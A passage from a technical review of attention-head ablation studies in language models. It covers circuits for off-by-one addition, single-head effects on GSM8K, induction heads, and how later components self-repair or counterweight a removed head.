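Ye and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy with a single head ablated. In an early experiment, they patched one head at a time and let the change pass through all later components. Five of the six function induction heads stood out at the last equals sign, but they measured differences in logits, not accuracy.

A rough estimate from their other figures suggests that patching H39.7 alone might be enough to make the model answer 6, even though many heads contribute. When they evaluated the circuit, $F$ averaged 7.17 on ordinary prompts and −1.26 on off-by-one prompts, a gap of 8.43. So on the latter, the off-by-one answer led by 1.26 logits, which is 15% of the gap. A swap with an $r$ above 15% would put the ordinary answer ahead on average, and H39.7 had an $r$ of 27%.

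The 27% estimate comes from prompts with four worked examples, on which the model was right only 33% of the time, and it leaves out any response from later components. Despite these weaknesses, it shows that how much a head contributes is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model loses without it. Removing a minor contributor can make the model answer wrongly if the right answer has only a small lead, while a large lead may let the model answer correctly even without its main contributor.

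With all heads outside the circuit knocked out, $F$ on off-by-one prompts was 0.56, so by the same arithmetic the circuit recovered 78.4% of the gap. Because $F$ was still positive, the ordinary answer remained slightly ahead. Adding back the remaining heads one at a time revealed six that improved the result, each with a direct effect below the 2% threshold. Including all six raised the recovered share to 89%, which puts the off-by-one answer ahead.

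### The same heads in other tasks

Ye and colleagues also ablated the six heads in tasks with a different first or second step. In one, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question and then give the next letter of the alphabet, so that B became C. In another, it had to move a letter two places along the alphabet. With the six heads ablated, accuracy fell to 12% on the first task and 36% on the second. Ablating the three weaker heads as well brought both figures to zero or close to it. These three had looked minor in the search on numbers but seem to matter more for letters, so a ranking of heads from one combination of steps may not hold for another.

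Base-8 addition shows how a drop in accuracy can suggest the wrong label for a head. Ablating the six heads lowered accuracy on these sums, but the heads don't seem to carry out base-8 arithmetic. In base 8, 25+16 is 43, whereas the ordinary sum is 41. Ye and colleagues examined the digits of the model's answers and found a cruder method, in which the model seems to compute the ordinary sum and sometimes adjust it. In 100 sums where only the last digit needed changing, the model changed it correctly in 14 and left both digits alone in 83. In 100 where both digits needed changing, it changed both in 16. It also changed a digit unnecessarily in 7 of 100 sums where the ordinary answer was already right. With the six heads ablated, it never changed a digit. The heads supply the adjustment, but the model doesn't reliably apply it to the right sums.

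The main finding also held in Llama-3 (8B), Mistral (7B) and Llama-2 (7B), where ablating the function induction heads made the model go back to ordinary addition. The Llama-2 result adds little evidence, because that model gave the off-by-one answer only 6% of the time before ablation. In every case, the researchers ablated a set of heads rather than a single head.

### One head and school mathematics

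Ablating a single head can greatly reduce accuracy on a task with many steps. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair and colleagues zeroed one of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 50.4%. GSM8K consists of math word problems that usually need several calculations, and the model writes out its working before it answers.

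Bair and colleagues did not find this head by testing all the heads separately. They ran the model 100 times on 100 problems, each time zeroing a different selection of about 2% of the heads, and fitted a regression to the scores:

$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ lists the scores, $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $x_j$ is the estimated change in score when head $j$ is off. A penalty pushes most of these estimates to zero, on the assumption that few heads matter. The researchers chose the heads with the most negative estimates, then zeroed them and measured the effect on the full data set.

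Each head was off in only about two of the 100 runs, so the ranking is noisy. On average, it recovered one of the two most important heads found by ablating every head individually. But the 28-point drop is a direct measurement made after the selection, so it doesn't depend on whether the regression ranked the other heads correctly.

The same model depended on single heads to very different degrees in different tasks. These figures show its score with the top-ranked head zeroed and with the top five zeroed together:

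| Task | Intact | One head zeroed | Five heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K mathematics | 78.5 | 50.4 | 30.1 |
| Writing short programs | 58.4 | 57.0 | 42.4 |
| Rhyming | 65.5 | 46.9 | 31.0 |
| Producing swear words | 100.0 | 18.2 | 14.6 |

Ablating only the top-ranked head lowered performance on the programming task by 1.4 points. An experimenter who stopped there might have concluded that no small group of heads mattered.

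Bair and colleagues do not name the head behind the GSM8K result, but it was probably L15H13 (head 13 in layer 15), because the five-head score matches a run in which that head was listed first. Earlier research on arithmetic in the same model found that L15H13 attends to the second number in a sum and L16H21 attends to the first. Zeroing both lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points, not much more than the 28 points from zeroing only one. Yet L16H21 ranked first when the researchers ablated heads individually, so its own effect was probably large too. If so, the two heads behave roughly like the AND gate described earlier. A sum needs both numbers, and losing either one causes most of the drop in accuracy. This would conflict with the regression's assumption that the effects of ablating different heads add up.

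### Losing a step or losing the combination

The GSM8K result shows that the model depends heavily on one head, but not that the head helps to combine steps. Zeroing the five heads chosen on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on a test of bare arithmetic by an average of 60 points. The model may still have set up the right calculations in the right order but made errors in computing them.

Even a modest loss of arithmetic skill could produce the whole drop, because errors build up over calculations as they do over tokens. If a problem takes four independent calculations, a model that gets each one right 94% of the time solves 78% of the problems, and at 84% per calculation it solves 50%. Teacher forcing could separate arithmetic errors from errors in choosing the next calculation, by testing whether the ablated model still chooses correctly when given the correct earlier results.

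Zeroing the one head left average accuracy unchanged on the four general benchmarks used for comparison, which rules out widespread damage. But all four are multiple-choice tests that require no written working, so they can't show whether the head also supports long answers on other subjects.

Without such comparisons, a single-head result can be badly misleading. Bair and colleagues found that zeroing L1H29, an early head in the same model, lowered GSM8K accuracy by 77.3 points, almost three times the drop from zeroing the probable arithmetic head. It also ruined performance on bare arithmetic, programming and most of the other tests. The model often repeated one sentence of its working, and on one programming test it answered every question with the same prime-checking function. The researchers call L1H29 a universal head and exclude such heads from their task-specific results.

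A head that processes a question's format can also appear to hold knowledge. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing L0H14 reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 60.4% to 23.7%, about what guessing would give. GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. Zeroing the head reduced accuracy similarly on other multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and Bair and colleagues suspect that small models have heads for this format. In a compositional test with a fixed format, a head that recognises the format will likewise look essential to the composition.

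### Removing copying heads

Induction heads are a natural place to study composition because each relies on a head in an earlier layer. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) trained small transformers to continue repeated sequences. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned the copying rule well enough to handle longer repeats and a different distribution of symbols, while a one-layer model learned only which symbols were common.

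Song and colleagues then removed induction heads from pretrained models. They identified these heads by their attention patterns on random repeated tokens, so the choice did not depend on the task or on any ablation. They removed 10 or more heads at a time, most often 50, and compared the result with removing the same number of random heads. They do not report a single-head ablation.

The effect of removing induction heads depended on whether the prompt was familiar. With ordinary English names, models could still complete a sentence with the right name after Song and colleagues removed 50 of these heads. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary symbols, removing the same heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random ones. They suggest that models can rely on memorised facts for familiar prompts but need induction heads for new ones. Testing only familiar combinations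 would have underestimated how much compositional generalisation depends on these heads.

Song and colleagues also used GSM8K, with ten worked solutions in each prompt, and a version built from 12 problem templates with new numbers and with symbols such as "@%" in place of names and objects. For Llama-3-70B, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Heads removed | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
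|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, induction heads | 89 | 88 | 92 | 86 | 60 | 51 |
| GSM8K, random heads | 89 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 |
| New symbols, induction heads | 96 | 96 | 95 | 61 | 40 | 51 |
| New symbols, random heads | 96 | 96 | 97 | 98 | 97 | 94 |

Ablating the first 100 induction heads caused no clear drop in accuracy, so ablating any one of them would probably have shown no effect. With 250 ablated, the model lost more than a third of its accuracy on GSM8K and almost half on the version with symbols. Llama-2-70B was less robust. Its GSM8K score fell from 59% to 41% when the first 50 heads were ablated, compared with 55% when random heads were ablated instead. Even models of about the same size therefore differ in how many heads they can lose without a clear drop in accuracy.

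Another experiment suggests why single induction heads may be easy to replace. The researchers shuffled the matrices that determine where induction heads attend, so that each head used another's, and the models' ability to copy fell only slightly. It fell much further when they used matrices from random heads instead. The induction heads seem to read from the same small set of directions in the residual stream. In GPT-2, removing 50 of these directions from the attention calculations of a quarter of all heads badly damaged copying, while keeping only those 50 did little harm. Ablating shared directions may therefore reveal more about composition than ablating a single head. But shuffling leaves a working matrix in every head, so it doesn't directly test whether the model can do without a given head.

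### Making heads attend to the right place

The studies so far removed something that worked, whereas Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs*, mostly made heads work better. Their tasks combine a fact from the prompt with general knowledge. For instance, after "John has an apple. Mary has a dog", the model has to complete "So Mary has a kind of" with "animal". It must find what Mary has and then recall what kind of thing that is. Some versions add a negation or ask whether a complete statement is true.

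They searched for circuits in Vicuna-33B, a language model with 60 layers of 52 heads, using a fast approximation to patching. For several groups of heads, they worked out where each head should attend if the circuit was right, such as from the end of the prompt to "dog". They then set the attention weight on that word to 1 and all other weights to 0. Forcing several groups of heads to attend correctly raised accuracy substantially, to near that of the larger Llama-3-70B on some tasks and above it on others.

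This method has an advantage over ablation when a model often fails. Ablation can't reveal much about answers that were already wrong, but correcting a head's attention can show that a failure began with the head attending to the wrong token. However, the correction supplies information the model had failed to find. A head forced to attend to "dog" receives part of the solution. Ni and colleagues therefore tried a milder version, borrowing attention weights from whichever head in the model came closest to the desired pattern. This helped less, and the experimenter still had to know the right pattern to choose the head.

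The same problem affects their most striking result. Vicuna-33B has two heads that become active on true statements and two that become active on false ones. When the right answer was yes, the researchers forced the "true" heads to attend correctly and knocked out the "false" heads. When it was no, they did the opposite. Accuracy rose by 6 percentage points in Vicuna-33B, and by 14 and 17 points with the corresponding heads in two smaller versions. But the researchers used the right answer to decide which heads to force and which to knock out, so the intervention pushed the model towards that answer. The result shows that these heads can influence the verdict, but it can't show that the model needs any one of them, because the researchers changed several heads at once and did not test them separately.

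### When the model writes out its reasoning

All these results depend on how much the model may write before it answers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, ablated the same heads with and without written reasoning. They showed a vision-language model two sample pictures labelled with a made-up word and asked it which of two new pictures the word also described. One new picture repeated the samples' pattern, such as small, large, small, with new objects. The other reused the samples' objects in a different pattern. The researchers counted how often the model chose the picture with the same pattern.

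They worked mainly with Gemma-4-26B, which has 30 layers. Patching each head separately identified a few that favoured the shared pattern, the strongest of them near the end of the network. They zeroed this head alone and then zeroed it together with the next two:

| Heads zeroed | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Strongest head | 86.7% | 100.0% |
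| Three strongest heads | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Each figure comes from 60 judgements, because each of the 30 trials was run with the two pictures in both orders. When the model answered without written reasoning, zeroing one head caused 8 errors in 60, and zeroing three reduced its accuracy to chance (50%). It would get that score by guessing or by always choosing the same position. It did not simply switch to matching objects, because it would then have scored close to 0%.

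With written reasoning, the model made no errors in any condition. A small effect could have gone unnoticed, because a perfect score on 60 judgements is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5% and the intact model also scored 100%. The table also doesn't include a control with random heads ablated. But with the same three heads ablated, accuracy was 50% without written reasoning and 100% with it, a difference too large for these limitations to explain.

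The way transformers generate text probably explains this. To answer directly, the model has to extract the pattern, compare it with two pictures and choose a letter in one pass through its layers. The strongest head acts near the end of that pass, so few layers remain that could compensate for its loss. If the model first writes "small, large, small", those words become part of its input, and even its first layers can use them when it produces the next token. Heads that process ordinary text can then compare the words with a description of each picture. In the reasoning that Minegishi and colleagues examined, models did state the shared pattern and then apply it to the new pictures. The researchers conclude that models that write out their reasoning reach the answer by a separate route that doesn't need the three heads.

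Gemma depends on the three heads when it answers immediately, but it can recognise the relation without them by this route. The three heads also matter when the output is longer than one letter. The researchers zeroed them while the model worked on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which it must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and write out a new grid. The share of correct cells fell further than when they zeroed three random heads. They didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the test doesn't show whether writing out the rule would have helped.

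A model can still depend on a single head when it writes out its reasoning. The Llama model that lost 28 points on GSM8K was already writing out its working. If the ablated head helps with arithmetic, writing more steps only gives the model more calculations to get wrong. Writing out steps may also make a model depend on heads that matter less when it answers in one word. Song and colleagues suggest that induction heads matter on GSM8K because the model has to copy its earlier results into later steps.

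When experimenters ablate a head during generation over many tokens, they need to report what the model wrote before the part they scored. To find out which part of the process needs the head, they could also give the ablated model the intact model's written reasoning and ask only for the answer, then do the reverse. If the ablated model succeeds with the intact model's reasoning but not with its own, it needs the head to work out the intermediate steps. If it fails even when given correct reasoning, it needs the head to use those steps.

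## How other components compensate for a removed head

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text it has already written can help it compensate for a missing head. Other components can also compensate within a single forward pass. Researchers have studied this most closely in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They agree that removing a head often changes the output of later components, which hides part of the damage, but they disagree about whether those components start doing something new or carry on as before. The answer affects how to interpret a small ablation effect.

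### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this task, formally called indirect-object identification. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the image-model study.) They built their test sentences from 15 templates. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. The model preferred the right name, here Mary, in 99.3% of the sentences. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's.

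Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the answer and found a circuit of 26 heads that works in three main steps. Some heads detect that John has already appeared. Others take this information to the end of the sentence, where it stops later heads from attending to John. The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output. The three main name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 (layer and head numbers start from zero). Two more heads, L10H7 and L11H10, also attend to Mary but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they help the model avoid confident mistakes.

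Most types of head in the circuit had several copies. To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known ones at once, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model and found that heads with little influence before were now the main contributors. They named eight of these backup name movers, although they describe the cutoff as arbitrary. Four behave much like the original name movers, and the other four attend partly or mainly to John.

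The two negative heads also changed. One lowered the correct name's logit by less than before, and the other, L10H7, began to raise it. The model therefore still favored the correct name partly because some heads promoted it more and others suppressed it less.

The name movers contribute more to the answer than any other heads in the intact model, but an experimenter who looked only at the 5% drop would conclude that they hardly matter. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training caused the redundancy.

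### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model trained without dropout, a 32-layer model with seven billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that asked for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They used resample ablation on whole attention layers, not single heads. Before and after each ablation, they measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the intact model's preferred answer.

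"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) measured how ablating a layer changes the logit of a language model's preferred answer. The researchers expected an ablation to lower this logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because losing the layer removes its direct contribution and might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In most layers and on most prompts, the logit fell by less. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less after the ablation.

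To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect across all the later layers. If $D_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$, the compensation is

$$C = \sum_{l\ \text{after the ablation}} \left(D_l^{\text{ablated}} - D_l^{\text{intact}}\right)$$

They then compared $C$ with the direct effect of the removed layer. A regression slope of 1 would mean that later layers restored everything. The slope was below 1 for every layer after the thirteenth. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. A middle layer that contributed 1 logit would therefore seem to contribute only about 0.3 when ablated.

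The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLPs that reduced their suppression, rather than from another attention layer replacing its effect. In earlier layers, changes in attention played a larger part.

McGrath and colleagues found that a model can develop compensation without dropout, and they regard the dropout explanation as disproved. But dropout may still have added to the redundancy in GPT-2, or in the small symbol model with its duplicate heads. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favor networks that can compensate for the loss, but they did not test this.

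### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda extended the question to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the right token's logit that the ablated head's own direct effect (DE) doesn't explain:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

For the head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. If removing it lowered the logit by 0.8 instead, the result would be −0.3, meaning that later components contributed less to the logit without the head, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage. If removing the head raised the logit by 0.1, self-repair would be 0.6, more than the head's direct effect.

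They applied this measure to models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, resample-ablating one head at a time and using up to a million tokens of text per model. A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so they based many of their averages on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. By this measure, self-repair occurred when many of the heads in the later layers were ablated, but it was usually incomplete, and ablating a head still did some noticeable harm.

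Self-repair varies widely around these averages, both between heads in the same layer and between tokens for a single head. There may be almost no repair on one token, while on another the model does better without the head. L20H14 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but its direct effect on a token did not predict how much the logit would change after the ablation. An experimenter therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming that a fixed share of the damage, say 70%, is hidden. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one simple explanation, and identified two mechanisms that each account for some of it.

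### Rescaling and erasure

Some self-repair happens without any later head or neuron responding. The normalisation step before the logits divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. A useful head often writes in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, and every remaining contribution grows. For a head with no later heads or MLPs to affect, Rushing and Nanda derive

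$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $+0.2$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The difference of 0.19 counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

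Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating this figure as precise. They used only the top 2% of tokens, and they counted negative shares as 0% and shares above 100% as 100%. On many tokens, rescaling makes up for more than the head's whole direct effect. An average of 30% could mean that rescaling outweighs the direct effect on 30% of the tokens and has little effect on the rest.

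The size of the rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalisation at its value from the intact run. Measuring the gap between two answers' logits instead of a single logit also helps, because rescaling multiplies all the logits and so changes the gap only in proportion to its size. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but only about 0.07 to the average gap of 3.56 between the two names.

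The other mechanism involves MLP neurons that partly erase what a head writes. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It is consistent with what McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers, but a few neurons often account for much of the erasure. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens.

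The neurons that compensate for a removed head usually differ from token to token. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens. These leading neurons are also not the only ones involved. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change a little after an ablation, and that many of these changes cancel out.

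### Copy suppression

Attention heads can erase other components' contributions too. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7, the negative name mover in GPT-2 small whose contribution changed sign when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. They found that it plays much the same role in all kinds of text.

Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" as the next word. This prediction is present in the residual stream, and L10H7's query matches it to the earlier "love", so the head attends there. The head then lowers the logit of "love", leaving more probability for "war". To measure how much of the head's behaviour this copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else from the head's output. The remaining output preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across general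 text.

In the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", so L10H7 attends to Mary and lowers its logit. Ablating the name movers weakens that prediction, so L10H7 has less to suppress. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced only the input that the two negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads had attended mainly to Mary, but after the change they attended about equally to both names.

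To work out how much self-repair these heads account for, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured each later component's direct effect on the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A component's share of the repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

By this measure, a head that moves from −2 to −1 contributes as much as one that moves from 0 to 1. L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39% of the repair.

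The backup heads also contributed. They have little effect on the answer in the intact model but begin to promote the right name when the name movers are removed. The weights suggest that when a name mover copies a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the negative heads suppress the right name less and the backup heads copy it more.

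McDougall and colleagues could not fully explain what suppresses the backup heads. Removing the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", made little difference to most of the backup heads, so they must respond to something else in the output.

Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and cancels the signal, so later heads don't copy it. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head copies the name instead. In support, they observe that the backup heads sometimes copy names in general text, so replacing missing heads isn't their only role. The backup heads also begin copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers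 normally read.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. The components that appear to compensate, they say, already respond to the head's signal in the intact model, in fixed proportion to its strength. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two cases, with the signal and without it. A component that switches on at a threshold could give the same two results as one that changes steadily. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal.

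The researchers tested four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. The researchers studied units smaller than heads, mostly individual MLP neurons, and in each model they found a core of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair reduced the gap between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%.

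Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement, $a'$ its activation on the paired statement, and $m$ the midpoint between them. At dose $\lambda$, the experimenter sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a')$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 inserts the value from the opposite statement. Rearranging the formula gives the dose for any replacement value $v$:

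$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 6. The dose is scaled so that a statement's own activation is +1, its partner's is −1 and the midpoint is 0. On the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of $2(0-6)/8=-1.5$, which goes beyond the false statement's value. On the false statement, it is a dose of $+1.5$, which strengthens the signal it was meant to remove. Mean ablation with an average of 6 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but for a pair with activations of 9 and 7, it gives a dose of −2 on the first statement. One ablation method can therefore remove, reverse or exaggerate the signal, depending on the prompt.

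At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later unit $r$. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the opposite statement, computed at the matching dose, and recorded how far the gap between the right and wrong answers fell. A positive $E_r$ means that the unit supports the right answer, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They found that

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

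The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal. The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

Neuron 8773 in layer 31 of Mistral, for example, has a constant of −0.393 and a slope of −0.398. The fitted line gives these contributions:

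| Dose $\lambda$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $E_r(\lambda)$ | −0.791 | −0.592 | −0.393 | −0.194 | +0.005 |

This neuron reduces the gap by about 0.79 in the intact model, but by only 0.39 when the core's signal is neutral. On the dose account, the neuron responds to the core's signal in the same way throughout, and only the signal has changed. Someone who compared just these two cases might call the neuron a backup, because its smaller reduction makes up for 0.40 of the loss.

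### How well the law holds

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The ratio may not hold for other components, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The count of 68 also comes from a test that checked only the slope, so units with a curved response could have passed.

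To test whether the relationship is a straight line, the researchers fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then measured the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was about 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do fairly well, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The results are good evidence against a sharp switch but weaker evidence for exact proportionality. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the law no longer holds.

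Ahmad and colleagues could also partly predict the size of each slope from the model's weights, by comparing what the core writes with what the later unit reads. The rank correlation ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This result is consistent with a connection that exists before any ablation, although the same comparison predicted the units' contributions in the intact model about as well.

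They then applied the method to whole heads in the GPT-2 name circuit, using name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and pairing sentences in which the two names were swapped. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, followed by L11H2 at −0.127. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, so an independent method also identified that head as the main source of opposition.

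Three heads did not pass. The other negative name mover, L11H10, had a curved response that became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the dose of L10H7, which suggests that L11H10 receives much of the signal through that head. The other two, L10H1 and L10H6, hardly responded. Both are among the four backup heads that Wang and colleagues found most similar to the original name movers. Of the other two in that group, L10H10 had a slope of only −0.018, and L9H0 is in the same layer as the core, so the core can't affect it. The law therefore has the least support for the heads most likely to be real backups.

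The design may explain this, because at a dose of 0 the name movers' output is an average of their outputs for the two names, so it still contains both names at half strength. If any copied name suppresses a backup head, that head would receive much the same signal at every dose. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with unrelated names, which removed both names from the output.

The GPT-2 result also depends on how the data are analyzed. Without the measurements from the intact model, two of the later heads no longer passed, while a head that the core can't reach passed. With another way of choosing the comparison values, all ten later heads passed. The law also doesn't cover every ordinary ablation. Mean ablation gave L9H6 a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9.

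### Dormant or already at work

Gong and colleagues, who developed conditional co-ablation to find backups, describe them as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad and colleagues say that the ablation activates nothing, because the opposition was already present before it.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues define a perfectly dormant backup with an example in which it contributes $(1-q)a$, where $q$ is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone. If $q$ can also take values in between, the contribution is a straight line in $q$ with a slope of $-a$. The backup therefore obeys the dose law exactly, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model.

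Neuron 4907 in layer 24 of Mistral comes close to this case. Its constant is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 when the core's signal is neutral. Researchers running an ordinary ablation study would call it a dormant backup, while Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight.

Whether a component affects the answer in the intact model is therefore a separate question from whether it responds gradually as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues have good evidence that most of the units they tested respond gradually, but they go too far in suggesting that such units always oppose the answer in the intact model. One counterweight, a part of head L22H20 in Mistral, has a constant of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so it supports the right answer by about 0.22 in the intact model and by more when the core's signal weakens.

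Backup heads also seem not to be completely dormant before the ablation, since measurements from the intact GPT-2 can partly identify them. The best method of this kind that Gong and colleagues tested ranked a known backup above another head about 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Conditional co-ablation did much better, at 94%. For the name task, the best-supported account is still that of McDougall and colleagues, in which some heads stop suppressing the answer and others start to promote it.

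The two groups that measured normalisation also report very different figures for its effect, but as percentages of different quantities. Rushing and Nanda estimate around 30%, comparing the rescaling of the token's entire logit with the direct effect of the ablated head. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% in the three neurons they checked. They calculated how much rescaling could have changed one neuron's contribution, as a share of the change they observed. A 2% rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, but changes a contribution of −0.79 by only about 0.016.

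Deleting a head also tends to shorten the residual stream, while inserting a value from the opposite statement can lengthen it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their limit doesn't apply to deletion. Their 4.5% figure is good evidence that rescaling did not create the counterweights, especially since all three neurons switched from opposition to support at high doses, which multiplying by a positive number can't cause. But the figure is no reason to lower the 30% estimate for ordinary head ablations.

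### What a small effect could mean

Suppose again that a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. A counterweight that subtracts 0.3 whenever the head is active would produce this result. So would a dormant backup that adds 0.3 once the head is gone. Further ablations would change the logit as follows:

| Component ablated | With a counterweight | With a dormant backup |
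|---|---|---|
| The head | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| The other component | +0.3 | 0 |
| Both | −0.2 | −0.5 |

If the head has a counterweight, the small ablation effect is accurate. The head adds only 0.2 to the answer after the counterweight cancels the rest of its signal, so the direct effect of 0.5 overstates its value to the intact model. If the head has a dormant backup, the full 0.5 reaches the answer in the intact model, and the ablation understates the head's contribution. The same result can therefore mean that the model uses little of the head's output or that another component can replace it. If rescaling caused the difference, neither is true, and freezing the normalisation would show this.

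Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less of a problem for researchers who only want to identify the components in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides a large share of their effect. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified. On narrow tasks, however, repair can be nearly complete. Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 reduced its preference for the right name by only 5%.

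### Beyond recall and copying

Most of this evidence comes from models that recalled or judged facts, copied names, or predicted the next word of ordinary text. None of the experiments required a model to combine known parts in a way it had not seen. The name task involves several steps, but the backups that Wang and colleagues identified all belong to the last step, where the model copies a name to the output.

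It is unclear whether earlier steps have similar protection. Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair. If that is generally true, a compositional task that relies on such heads could be more fragile than the name task. However, the small symbol model had duplicates for heads in the middle of its circuit, which suggests that earlier steps can also have backups.

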